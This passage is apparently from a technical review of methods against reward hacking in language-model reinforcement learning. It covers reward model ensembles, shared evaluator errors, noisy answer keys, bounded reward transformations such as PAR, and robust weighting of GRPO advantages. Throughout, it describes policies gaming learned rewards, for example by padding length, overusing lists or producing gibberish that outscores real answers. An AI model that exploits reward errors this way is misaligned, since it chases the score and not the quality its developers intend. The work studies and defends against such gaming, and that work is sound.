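The calculation also leaves out the KL penalty, which stops the growth once the log odds have risen by Δ/β. For a 10-point reward gap and β = 0.04, that limit is 250, but a hack that starts at one-in-a-million odds reaches even odds after a rise of only 13.8. The penalty also allows a large rise with pass/fail rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that assumes each round of GRPO fully maximises its penalised objective. Under this formula, the odds of a rewarded response rise to at least about e^(2/β) times their value under the reference policy, which is a factor of e^50 at β = 0.04.

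### What happens at the breakdown point

Past its breakdown point, median-of-means stops filtering out hacks and gives nearly the same answer as the ordinary average, rather than an erratic one. Suppose the reward model overrates each hack by a large amount B. One hack then raises the average of a block of 100 responses by B/100. When hacks make up 1% of responses, the typical block contains one, so median-of-means rises by about B/100, as the ordinary average does.

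This sequence assumes that hacks earn their full advantage while they are still rare, which a robust method could prevent. If a cap reduces the 10-point gap to 2 points, the log odds grow by 0.06 per update, and the hack takes 230 updates instead of 46 to go from one in a million to even odds. If the method gives extreme scores no weight, the hack's share does not grow toward the breakdown point, so early protection could last for the whole run.

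That objection holds for hacks that stand out from the start. But a hack worth only 2 points also reaches even odds in 230 updates, and no outlier rule would slow it down, because its score looks ordinary. A policy could also reach large errors in small steps, because each hack that becomes common shifts the range of normal scores. The four-premise argument is therefore strong for moderate errors that the policy can learn gradually, and weaker for isolated, enormous ones.

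### Comparing evaluators whose errors differ

One reward model's scores alone can't be used to tell deserved high scores from undeserved ones. Comparing several evaluators adds information if their errors differ. Suppose each of five reward models has an independent 10% chance of overrating any given exploit. One overrating is enough to raise the mean, and the probability of at least one is 41%. The median fails only if three or more models overrate the exploit, which has a probability of 0.9%. The minimum fails only if all five overrate it, which has a probability of 0.001%.

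Training can search through many exploits, so even a small failure rate matters. Of 10,000 such exploits, about 86 would get past the median, and an expected 0.1 would get past the minimum. But the minimum is not statistically robust. Its breakdown point is zero, because a single model that wrongly gives a good response a very low score can determine the result. The minimum is a pessimistic rule that reduces overrating but increases underrating.

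The same reasoning applies to human raters. Majority voting reduces errors that differ between raters, but it can make shared errors more frequent. If each rater errs independently on 25% of comparisons, a majority vote of five is wrong on 10% and a majority vote of nine on 5%. But suppose raters tend to like long answers, so each chooses wrongly 60% of the time when the worse response is longer. A majority vote of five is then wrong on 68% of those comparisons.

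### How well ensembles work

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five small reward models. They took both the preference labels and the gold reward from a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels. The five models were trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the examples. To combine the five scores, the researchers compared using the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

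In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles of reward models with 44 million parameters improved the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. With noisy labels, optimising the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, but optimising its minimum score or penalising variance among the scores did not. Under PPO, these last two methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance.

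Disagreement between members helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of the five scores grew about 2.5 times during PPO when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. Training on the mean had moved the policy towards responses that only some members overrated.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fitted five reward models to each, so they could compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. All 25 reward models for a task had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But among the largest summarisation models, two with different pretraining seeds gave the highest score to the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time,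 compared with 57% for two with the same pretraining seed.

The table gives their results for the largest reward models, using ensembles that differ in pretraining. The best-of-n columns show how often the selected response had a higher gold reward than one from the initial policy. The reinforcement learning columns show the gold reward itself at β = 0.01.

| Rule | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant, best of 32 | Summaries, reinforcement learning | Assistant, reinforcement learning |
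|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% | 77.9% | 1.73 | 2.25 |
| Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% | 2.37 | 2.65 |
| Median | 88.9% | 79.8% | 2.43 | 2.61 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% | 2.40 | 2.69 |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% | not reported | not reported |

Every ensemble beat the single model, but the median had no consistent advantage over the mean. If one wildly wrong member had been the main problem, the median should have done clearly better. Using more varied members mattered more than the rule for combining them. In best-of-64 summaries, the mean of models that shared their pretraining reached 87.3%, below every other ensemble in the table.

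Ensembles did not always prevent overoptimisation. With the smallest reward models, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 on the summarisation task reduced the gold reward from −0.35 to −0.87 under the median of five differently pretrained models, and from −0.40 to −1.78 under a single model. The gold reward may also overstate how well all these methods work, because the model that supplied it was trained on the same preference data. There was more reward hacking according to a separate evaluator that was not trained on those data.

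### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five reward hacks that ensembles did not stop. On the assistant task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data used a list format, but training against the ensemble raised the share to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward measured factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models in the ensemble all scored these changes as improvements, so taking the median score or penalizing differences between scores could not have detected the error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves far from the training data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

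Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the limit into a formula. If J evaluators have errors with equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

As J grows, this approaches ρσ² rather than zero. In tests with learned reward models, a panel of four was worth only about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of evaluators would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The panel may be worth somewhat more than these tests suggest, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and any error in that judge's scores looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

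When a search picks the highest-scoring of K responses, the panel's error can inflate the winning score. If the error's tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, the expected inflation is at most √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the panel's error (strictly, a slightly larger quantity unless the error is Gaussian). At K = 32, the bound is 2.6σ for one evaluator, 2.2σ for a panel equivalent to 1.5 independent evaluators, and 1.3σ for four independent evaluators, where σ is the standard deviation of a single evaluator's error.

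No rule for combining scores can separate an error that all the evaluators share from the true quality of the response. If we add any nonzero function of the response to the true quality and subtract it from every evaluator's error, the shared error changes, but the scores and the disagreement among evaluators stay the same. Finding the shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the panel, such as an exact check of the answer.

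Afrin and Shihab's comparison of rules is consistent with this. They used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. Choosing by the judges' mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and choosing by their minimum score gave one for 10.8%, a difference well within the uncertainty. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. They did not test the median. The small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could not have revealed modest differences between the rules.

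Evaluators from different model families can still make the same errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment with four evaluators built on Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes" when judging a solution. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

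Weight averaging is an alternative to an ensemble that takes less compute to run. Developers fine-tune several reward models from the same starting point and average their parameters into one network. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the inventors of weight averaging found it more accurate than an ensemble of predictions on unfamiliar data. But averaging does not remove errors that all the models share. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested weight averaging and two other designs with reward models that all preferred responses with a particular bias. Under PPO, the share of biased responses rose with all three designs. It rose fastest with weight averaging, where it eventually reached 100%.

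Developers can reduce shared errors by collecting new data where the policy exploits them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* added examples of the empty openings to the training data and produced judges that were harder to fool. Dann and colleagues propose a general version of this approach for simulators. Their method searches for the policy that best exploits the simulator's errors, then collects real data along that policy's path. In their control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that matter most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

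### One formula for pessimism

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single expression. They treat the reward r of a given response as uncertain, with a distribution p that an ensemble's scores can approximate. An imagined adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β KL(Q‖p) for doing so. The lowest value the adversary can reach is

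−β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

Using this value in place of the score gives a pessimistic reward. When β is very large, the adversary can barely move away from p, so the value is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the value approaches the minimum. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the value is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance-penalized reward of Coste and colleagues with a penalty weight of 1/(2β).

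Suppose four reward models score a response 3 and the fifth scores it −7. The mean is 1, the median is 3 and the minimum is −7.

| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty, μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | −5.4 | −9 |
| 0.04 | −6.9 | −249 |

At the small penalty weights common in fine-tuning, the exact formula gives nearly the lowest score in the ensemble, while the variance penalty gives a score far below that. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the finer shape of a distribution well. Even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. Their method allows the adversary's β to differ from the β in the policy's objective, and this example suggests that the adversary's β should usually be much larger.

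This formula does not cover the median, which in the example ignores the only low score. Ignoring that score is right if it is a mistake but wrong if the response is a hack, so choosing between a median and a pessimistic rule means judging which is more likely. Uncertainty alone does not imply pessimism. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment changes the signs in the formula, so uncertainty raises the reward.

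The formula also fails if the distribution of possible rewards has a heavy lower tail, because the average of e^(−r/β) is then infinite and estimates from a few scores are unstable. Hahami and colleagues suggest using quantiles instead, for example by averaging only the worst few per cent of the possible rewards.

### Random flips and wrong answer keys

Pass/fail rewards allow a cleaner test of random noise against systematic error, because experimenters can corrupt correct rewards in controlled ways. In the random version, they flip each reward independently. If a wrong answer passes with probability ρ+ and a correct one fails with probability ρ−, the expected reward is

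ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) × true reward.

Correct answers still earn more on average as long as the two flip rates, ρ+ and ρ−, add up to less than one. El Mansouri and colleagues show that for Dr. GRPO, the GRPO variant without division by the standard deviation, the flips multiply the expected gradient by 1 − ρ+ − ρ− and leave its direction unchanged. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, 70% of the gradient remains. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, so the share that remains depends on the prompt. At the same rates, 70% remains if the policy solves the problem half the time, but only 45% if it solves it one time in 20.

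The correction subtracts ρ+ from each reward and divides by 1 − ρ+ − ρ−. GRPO's standardisation cancels any such linear change, so the method also replaces the standard deviation with an estimate of its noise-free value. On grade-school mathematics with flip rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the correction raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 48.4% to 56.3%, compared with 74.3% with noise-free rewards. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, it raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% the model reached with noise-free rewards. This suggests that either the correction does more than remove noise or results vary considerably between runs.

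Shen and colleagues also flipped rewards at random. At a 20% flip rate, GRPO made no meaningful progress in 100 steps, while their method, which gives less weight to groups where noise distorts the advantages most, kept improving the model. At similar flip rates, El Mansouri and colleagues found that accuracy under GRPO fell only from 78.4% to 75.7%. The two results may be compatible, since random flips weaken the learning signal without reversing it, and a longer run can make up for slow progress.

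El Mansouri and colleagues then applied their correction to real reward models, whose errors are not random flips. One model rejected 39% of correct answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones, and correcting for these rates raised the Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. This gain does not show that the method removes systematic error. When all prompts share one pair of rates, subtracting the group mean cancels the shift by ρ+, so the correction under Dr. GRPO only multiplies every advantage by the same number, here 1.7. That strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty but cannot change which responses training encourages.

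In the systematic version, some questions have a wrong reference answer. Every response that matches it passes and every correct response fails, so the expected reward on those questions is higher for the wrong answer than for the correct one. Even if the error entered the answer key at random, it has the same effect each time the question comes up.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined earlier reports that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset were correct. After removing these, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems with wrong answers. Its accuracy was 8.5% to 10.0% lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than after training that rewarded only the right answer format. The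 wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes, so they were easy for it to reproduce, and it earned 149% more reward during training than it did with the correct key.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested errors that a model is already prone to make, by replacing the correct answer with the model's most frequent wrong one. Llama models earned high rewards but then did poorly on new problems, while Qwen models still improved with nearly all the answers corrupted. The Qwen result may be compatible with Zhu and Kang's despite the apparent conflict, because a model can improve by learning the expected format and still perform well below the level it would have reached with correct answers.

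Zhu and Kang tested five modifications of GRPO when half of the answers used for training were wrong. These included a noise correction given the true error rates and several methods that change how GRPO clips its updates. None improved on plain GRPO by more than 2% on all benchmarks, and all remained 3.1% to 7.3% below plain GRPO trained on correct answers. The noise correction assumes random flips, so it could not identify the questions on which the reward ranked answers in the wrong order.

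Ordinary human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The noise correction did not consistently improve on plain GRPO when applied to the original examples.

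## Bounding the reward before training on it

A developer who cannot tell which high scores are wrong can still limit their influence by passing every score through a bounded function before training the policy on it. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, in which a policy gains unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Whether a bound also prevents ordinary reward hacking depends on where it is set and how strong the KL penalty is.

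### Five transformations

In this table, U is the raw score, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores during training, and U_ref is the score of a response to the same prompt from the reference policy.

| Transformation | Reward used in training | Range | What sets the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | min(U, c) | at most c | the developer |
| Clipping | U, moved to the nearer limit if it lies outside μ − s to μ + s | 2s wide | scores during training |
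| Min-max scaling | (U − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far) | 0 to 1 | scores during training |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(U − U_ref), with U_ref at the 85th percentile | at most 0 | reference policy |
| Preference as Reward (PAR) | σ(U − U_ref), averaged over several reference responses | 0 to 1 | reference policy |

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed the log-sigmoid in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, and Fu and colleagues proposed PAR. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(U − U_ref) is the reward model's probability that a rater prefers the new response to the reference response.

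The last three transformations are strictly increasing, so the response with the highest raw score for a prompt also has the highest transformed score. Best-of-n sampling therefore picks the same response with either score, even if that response is a hack. A ceiling or clipping can make a hack tie with responses that had lower raw scores, but can't rank it below them.

The log-sigmoid does change the size of the gaps between scores, which determines the KL-penalised optimum and the gradient. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the reward model gives one response a 99% chance of beating the reference response and another a 99.9% chance. Their raw scores differ by 2.3 points, so at β = 1 the optimal policy multiplies the second response's odds against the first by 10. The log-sigmoid reduces this factor to 1.01. A weaker penalty undoes much of that reduction, and at β = 0.005 the log-sigmoid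 factor is about 6.

Min-max scaling is linear while the minimum and maximum scores stay fixed, and dividing every reward by a constant has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the KL coefficient β by that constant. If the scores span 20 points, min-max scaling at β = 0.005 has the same optimum as raw scores at β = 0.1. Some of the benefit of min-max scaling may therefore come from a stronger KL penalty.

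A nonlinear transformation also needs a meaningful zero, which raw scores lack. Suppose two responses to a prompt score 8 and 10. An uncentred sigmoid shrinks the two-point gap to 0.0003, while a sigmoid centred on a reference score of 9 shrinks it to 0.46. Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid without centring did worse than raw scores, and that centring without the log-sigmoid made no difference. Fu and colleagues found that an uncentred sigmoid did much worse than PAR, even when PAR used only one reference response per prompt.

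### When a ceiling keeps a hack rare

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective fixes the relative probability of any two responses. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, writes this out as

π*(y1)/π*(y2) = π0(y1)/π0(y2) × e^((U1 − U2)/β).

The condition that follows is a calculation from this formula, not a result from the literature. Suppose the responses that use a certain hack have total probability q under the reference policy and all score at the ceiling c, while ordinary responses score about u. At the optimum, the odds of a hack against an ordinary response are then about q × e^((c − u)/β). The hack stays in the minority only if

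(c − u)/β < ln(1/q).

For a hack with q = 10^−6, a ceiling of 5 and a typical score of 1, the right-hand side is 13.8. At β = 1 the left-hand side is 4, and the optimal policy uses the hack about once in 18,000 responses. Without the ceiling, a hack that scored 20 would outnumber ordinary responses by about 180 to 1. At β = 0.1 the left-hand side is 40, and the hack dominates despite the ceiling. To prevent this, the developer would have to lower the ceiling below 2.4, which would also remove most of the reward for honest improvement.

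The condition is too strict if good responses also reach the ceiling. If they do so with probability h under the reference policy, the ratio of good responses to hacks at the ceiling stays at h to q for every β, as with pass/fail rewards. When h is one in 1,000 and q is one in a million, hacks never make up more than about 0.1% of responses. A ceiling can therefore limit hacking even under a very weak penalty, if good responses reach it much more often than hacks do.

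Fu and colleagues trained with β = 0.005. Under PAR, an ordinary response earns about 0.5 and the ceiling is 1, so the left-hand side of the condition is (1 − 0.5)/0.005 = 100. A hack therefore stays rare relative to ordinary responses only if its reference probability is below e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44. The 133-token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by direct search, with a log-probability near −1,340, would meet this condition, but a hack common enough for training to discover by sampling would not.

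A reward near the ceiling is also little assurance that a response is good. To come within 0.005 of the ceiling, a response must outscore the reference response by 5.3 points, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.5%. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted preferences tracked an outside judge's verdicts only up to about 80%. The optimum therefore lies well within the range where high scores are least reliable, so any benefit from PAR must come mainly from its effect on the course of training.

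One of their control experiments supports this conclusion. It used a steeper sigmoid shifted to the right, σ(3(U − U_ref − 3)). This function has the same ceiling as PAR and is within 0.005 of it at a lead of 4.8 points, so the two optima should be similar. But with the shifted sigmoid, the policy improved more slowly at first and later began to hack the reward.

### How the transformations performed

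Fu and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma2-2B, a small open model. They first trained it by imitation, then ran PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. Their reward model ordered about 70% of held-out pairs correctly. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, judged the resulting policies on two benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2.0 results are win rates against the starting model, corrected for response length, and the MT-Bench results are scores out of 10 for two-turn conversations.

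| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Running standardisation, (U − μ)/s | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

A win rate near zero means that training ruined the model. When asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy trained on raw scores produced an incoherent string of technical words.

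The log-sigmoid's weaker showing in Fu and colleagues' later comparison is compatible with the original paper's result. Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model at many penalty weights, and the log-sigmoid beat raw scores at every level of KL divergence, according to two evaluators. It also led to fewer needless lists and fewer answers that merely told the user to consult a professional. In the later comparison it still beat raw scores by a wide margin. One possible reason it did less well there is that Fu and colleagues used a single, very weak penalty. Another is that the log-sigmoid has no lower bound. A response 20 points below the reference gets a reward of about −20, so the critic still has to predict some very large negative values.

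The log-sigmoid also helps when developers add up several rewards. With raw scores, a huge overestimate of helpfulness can make up for a harmful answer. With log-sigmoid rewards, no score can contribute more than zero, so a failure on one measure keeps the total low however high the other scores are. Wang and colleagues show that the sum is the log-probability that the response is good on every measure, if the judgements on each measure are independent.

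The benchmark figures all come from the end of one pass through the data, long after the raw-score policy had collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run, so a developer who stopped the raw-score run at the right moment could have obtained a policy of similar quality. PAR's main advantage is that it gives the developer a longer period in which to stop. During a second pass through the data, PAR's win rate stayed high, while those of min-max scaling and a weight-averaged reward model declined.

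The shape of the sigmoid helps explain why hacking takes longer to set in. If an ordinary improvement scores one point above the reference and a hack scores ten points above it, the hack's lead is ten times as large in raw scores. Under PAR, the two leads become 0.23 and 0.50, so training reinforces the hack only about twice as strongly.

Training also slows as the policy's scores approach the ceiling. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a policy's responses earn nearly equal rewards, the objective is almost flat and policy gradient training progresses slowly, however accurate the reward model is. The slowdown is usually a drawback, but it is useful when the remaining gains would come mostly from reward model errors.

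Fu and colleagues also give a stability theorem, which bounds the variance of the total discounted reward by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount per token. At their setting of γ = 0.999, the bound is one million, which is too loose to explain stable training. A simpler and better explanation is that PAR gives its reward only once, at the end of the response, and this reward lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25. Apart from the KL terms, the critic therefore never has to predict widely scattered values.

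### Why clipping failed

Clipping also limits rewards, yet it did no better than raw scores, possibly because its limits move with the policy. Hacks raise both the running mean μ and the standard deviation s, and therefore the upper limit μ + s. Suppose ordinary responses score about 0, a hack scores 20, and the running statistics keep up with the current policy. When 1% of responses are hacks, the upper limit is 2.2, so clipping removes most of the gap between a hack and an ordinary response. The limit rises to 8 when 10% are hacks and to 20 when 50% are, at which point clipping has no effect. Running standardisation is subject to the same drift and has no upper limit at all.

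Under PAR and the log-sigmoid, by contrast, the bounds depend on the reference policy's responses, which do not change during training.

Two sets of experiments support the drift explanation. Fu and colleagues trained with fixed ceilings on the raw score, and lower ceilings led to a lower proxy reward and a higher win rate. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. Fixed ceilings and clipping both keep the raw units, so the difference in their results probably comes from the movement of the clipping limits.

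The second comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), an early study of PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. Under plain PPO, the policy's scores drifted from their original distribution and developed a long tail. The researchers then standardised each score with the historical mean and standard deviation and clipped the result. Even with a tight limit of 0.3 standard deviations, training was stable only for a time, and the same warning signs kept growing. Looser limits produced higher rewards late in training, but not better responses in human evaluation. Only a penalty on KL divergence or a bonus for varied output kept training stable for long.

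Min-max scaling complicates this explanation, because its bounds move too and it still reached 67.0%. The difference may be that a new record score widens the range, which shrinks the reward for any given improvement. If the range grows from 5 to 20 points, that reward falls to a quarter, while the KL penalty stays the same. A hack that sets records therefore strengthens the penalty relative to the reward, whereas under clipping it raises the maximum reward. This protection is temporary, because the record eventually stops rising and a common hack then earns nearly the full reward. That fits the decline in the second pass. A cleaner test of drift would freeze μ and s at their starting values and change nothing else.

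### Where PAR made less difference

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared PAR with raw scores on four base models, using Anthropic's helpfulness data and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Two of the researchers also rated 200 pairs of responses from the PAR runs. They put the policy's win rate at 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

When models were trained with PPO on raw scores, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B both collapsed, and Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero. Training with PAR remained stable on both. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse on raw scores, and the two rewards gave similar results. Fu and colleagues suspect that this model's earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive to the choice of reward.

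The benefit was smaller under GRPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate with raw scores fell from about 68% to 52% while the proxy reward kept rising. With PAR, it fell only to about 62%. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, reached about 74%, so bounding the reward was not the best option for this model. On Qwen3-4B-Base, PAR ended slightly behind raw scores, at 81% against 84%.

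Besides the lack of a critic, GRPO's standardisation of rewards within each group probably contributes to this. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this step cancels only linear changes to the rewards. Min-max scaling would therefore not change GRPO's advantages as long as the same minimum and maximum are used for every response in a group, but a sigmoid does change the advantages. For example, five responses might score −1, 0, 1, 2 and 10 points relative to the reference, with the last being a hack.

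| Lead over the reference response | Advantage with raw scores | Advantage with PAR |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.87 | −1.55 |
| 0 | −0.61 | −0.67 |
| 1 | −0.36 | 0.21 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.78 |
| 10 (hack) | 1.93 | 1.23 |

PAR still encourages the hack most, but it also encourages the two better honest responses, which raw scores would discourage.

The bound stops helping once the whole group scores near the ceiling. If four responses earn 0.990 and a hack earns 0.999, the hack's advantage is 2.0, the maximum for a group of five even with unbounded rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same problem in training language-model agents, where a small bounded bonus came to dominate the updates. The algorithm standardised rewards over as many as 200 steps, so a single step could have an advantage of about 14. If the algorithm rescales rewards after they are bounded, the bound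 does not carry over to the advantage.

### Restraining the reward model's scores

Developers can also discourage extreme scores while they fit the reward model. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, a hinge loss, max(0, m − gap), stops pushing two scores apart once the gap between them reaches m. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes another method, a logarithmic barrier that penalises scores as they approach −5 or 5. The barrier is meant to keep scores from different reward models in the same range, so that PPO does not need retuning for each one.

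Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace large scores to the reward model's internal states. The score is the product of a final state and a vector of weights. The length of the weight vector hardly changed during fitting, so the score gaps grew mainly because the internal states of chosen and rejected responses moved apart. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss:

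λ × (average of all scores in the batch)².

The paper describes this as a penalty on individual outliers, but the formula does not quite support that. A batch with scores of 100 and −100 averages zero and incurs no penalty. The printed gradient is proportional to each response's own score, which matches a different penalty, the average of the squared scores. Over many random batches, the printed formula discourages pairs whose scores are both high or both low, so it limits offsets between prompts more than gaps between responses to the same prompt.

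The method nevertheless worked in Hong and colleagues' tests. They fitted reward models of several sizes to 51,200 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. On new prompts and on responses from unfamiliar language models, the regularised versions agreed with the gold model more closely than the ordinary ones. The hinge loss sometimes beat the ordinary loss, while dividing the score gap by the size of the two scores always did worse. They then trained policies with RLOO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. The gold reward stopped improving in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the regularised one. Since RLOO's baseline already cancels the prompt offsets, the improvement must come from changes in how the reward model spaces or ranks responses to the same prompt.

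The regularisation also involves a trade-off. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, increasing λ from 0 to 0.01 raised accuracy on subtle comparisons from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy ones from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. With λ = 0.001, a policy trained on the resulting rewards won 9.0% of length-controlled AlpacaEval comparisons, against 8.4% with the ordinary reward model. The gain is small, but the responses were 39% shorter, which suggests that the policy exploited length bias less.

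Other results are less encouraging. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested a penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, with weights of up to 0.1, but left it out of the default setup. Fu and colleagues' comparison on Gemma2-2B included a reward model fitted with a penalty on squared scores, and the policy trained with it had a win rate of 0.0%.

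A penalty of this kind acts only on the texts used to fit the reward model, so it doesn't prevent an enormous score for a text unlike any of them, such as the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers. Applying a sigmoid to the reward model's output bounds the score of every possible text, including those that only the trained policy would write.

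## Bounding the influence of one response on the gradient

GRPO can undo a bound on the reward when it rescales the scores, so a developer can instead bound each response's final weight. This limits how far a single response can push the model in one update. Whether it also stops a hack depends on whether the weight keeps growing, levels off or falls back to zero at very high scores.

### Influence functions

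The influence function of an estimator describes how much one observation moves it. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in a 1968 doctoral thesis. Suppose an estimator T gives the value T(F) for a distribution F, and a small share ε of the probability moves to the value x. The influence function is the resulting change in the estimate divided by ε, in the limit of small ε:

IF(x) = lim [T((1 − ε)F + εδ_x) − T(F)] / ε, as ε → 0.

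Here δ_x is a distribution with all its probability at x. In a sample of n values, one value at x shifts the estimate by about IF(x)/n. For the mean, IF(x) = x − μ, which grows without limit. For the median of a standard Gaussian, IF(x) is 1.25 for every positive x and −1.25 for every negative x, so a value of 1,000 has the same effect as a value of 1.

Catoni's and Huber's estimates are both the value of y that solves an equation of the form Σ ψ(X_i − y) = 0, and the influence function of such an estimator is proportional to ψ. The table compares three shapes of ψ, where u is the distance from the centre.

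| Shape | ψ(u) | u = 1 | u = 4 | u = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded (the mean) | u | 1 | 4 | 500 |
| Bounded (Huber, threshold 2) | u, limited to the range −2 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Redescending (Tukey's biweight, cutoff 9) | u(1 − (u/9)²)² between −9 and 9, otherwise 0 | 0.98 | 2.58 | 0 |

Huber's ψ is the slope of a loss that is quadratic near zero and linear beyond a threshold. *Tuning free Catoni type joint robust estimation* (2025) gives the usual threshold as 1.345 standard deviations, which makes the estimator 95% as efficient as the mean on Gaussian data.

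*Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Tian et al., 2026) uses a family of functions that covers all three shapes with one parameter, α. For large u, ψ(u) is proportional to u^(α−1), so it is linear at α = 2 and constant at α = 1, and it falls towards zero when α is below 1.

In the policy gradient, each response is an observation that contributes its weight times ∇ log π(y|x). A response with an extreme score can distort the update through its own large weight and by shifting the centre and scale that determine the weights of the other responses in its group. Limiting its weight does not remove the second effect. The norm of ∇ log π(y|x) also tends to grow with the number of tokens, so a bounded weight does not strictly bound the influence of a very long response unless the algorithm averages over tokens, as GRPO's original loss does.

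### A group with one enormous score

Suppose eight responses to a prompt have rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 1,000, and the last is a hack. Without the hack, GRPO would give the other seven advantages from −1.5 to 1.5, a range of 3. The table compares different weightings on all eight rewards. The Huber and biweight rows apply the ψ from the previous table to each reward's distance from the median, measured in median absolute deviations (MADs). The MAD is the median distance from the median, here 2 points.

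| Weighting | Weight of reward 1 | Weight of reward 7 | Range of the seven | Weight of reward 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean (Dr. GRPO) | −127.5 | −121.5 | 6 | 871.5 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | −0.387 | −0.369 | 0.018 | 2.65 |
| Subtract the median, divide by the standard deviation | −0.011 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 3.02 |
| Subtract the median, divide by the MAD | −1.75 | 1.25 | 3 | 498 |
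| Huber | −1.75 | 1.25 | 3 | 2 |
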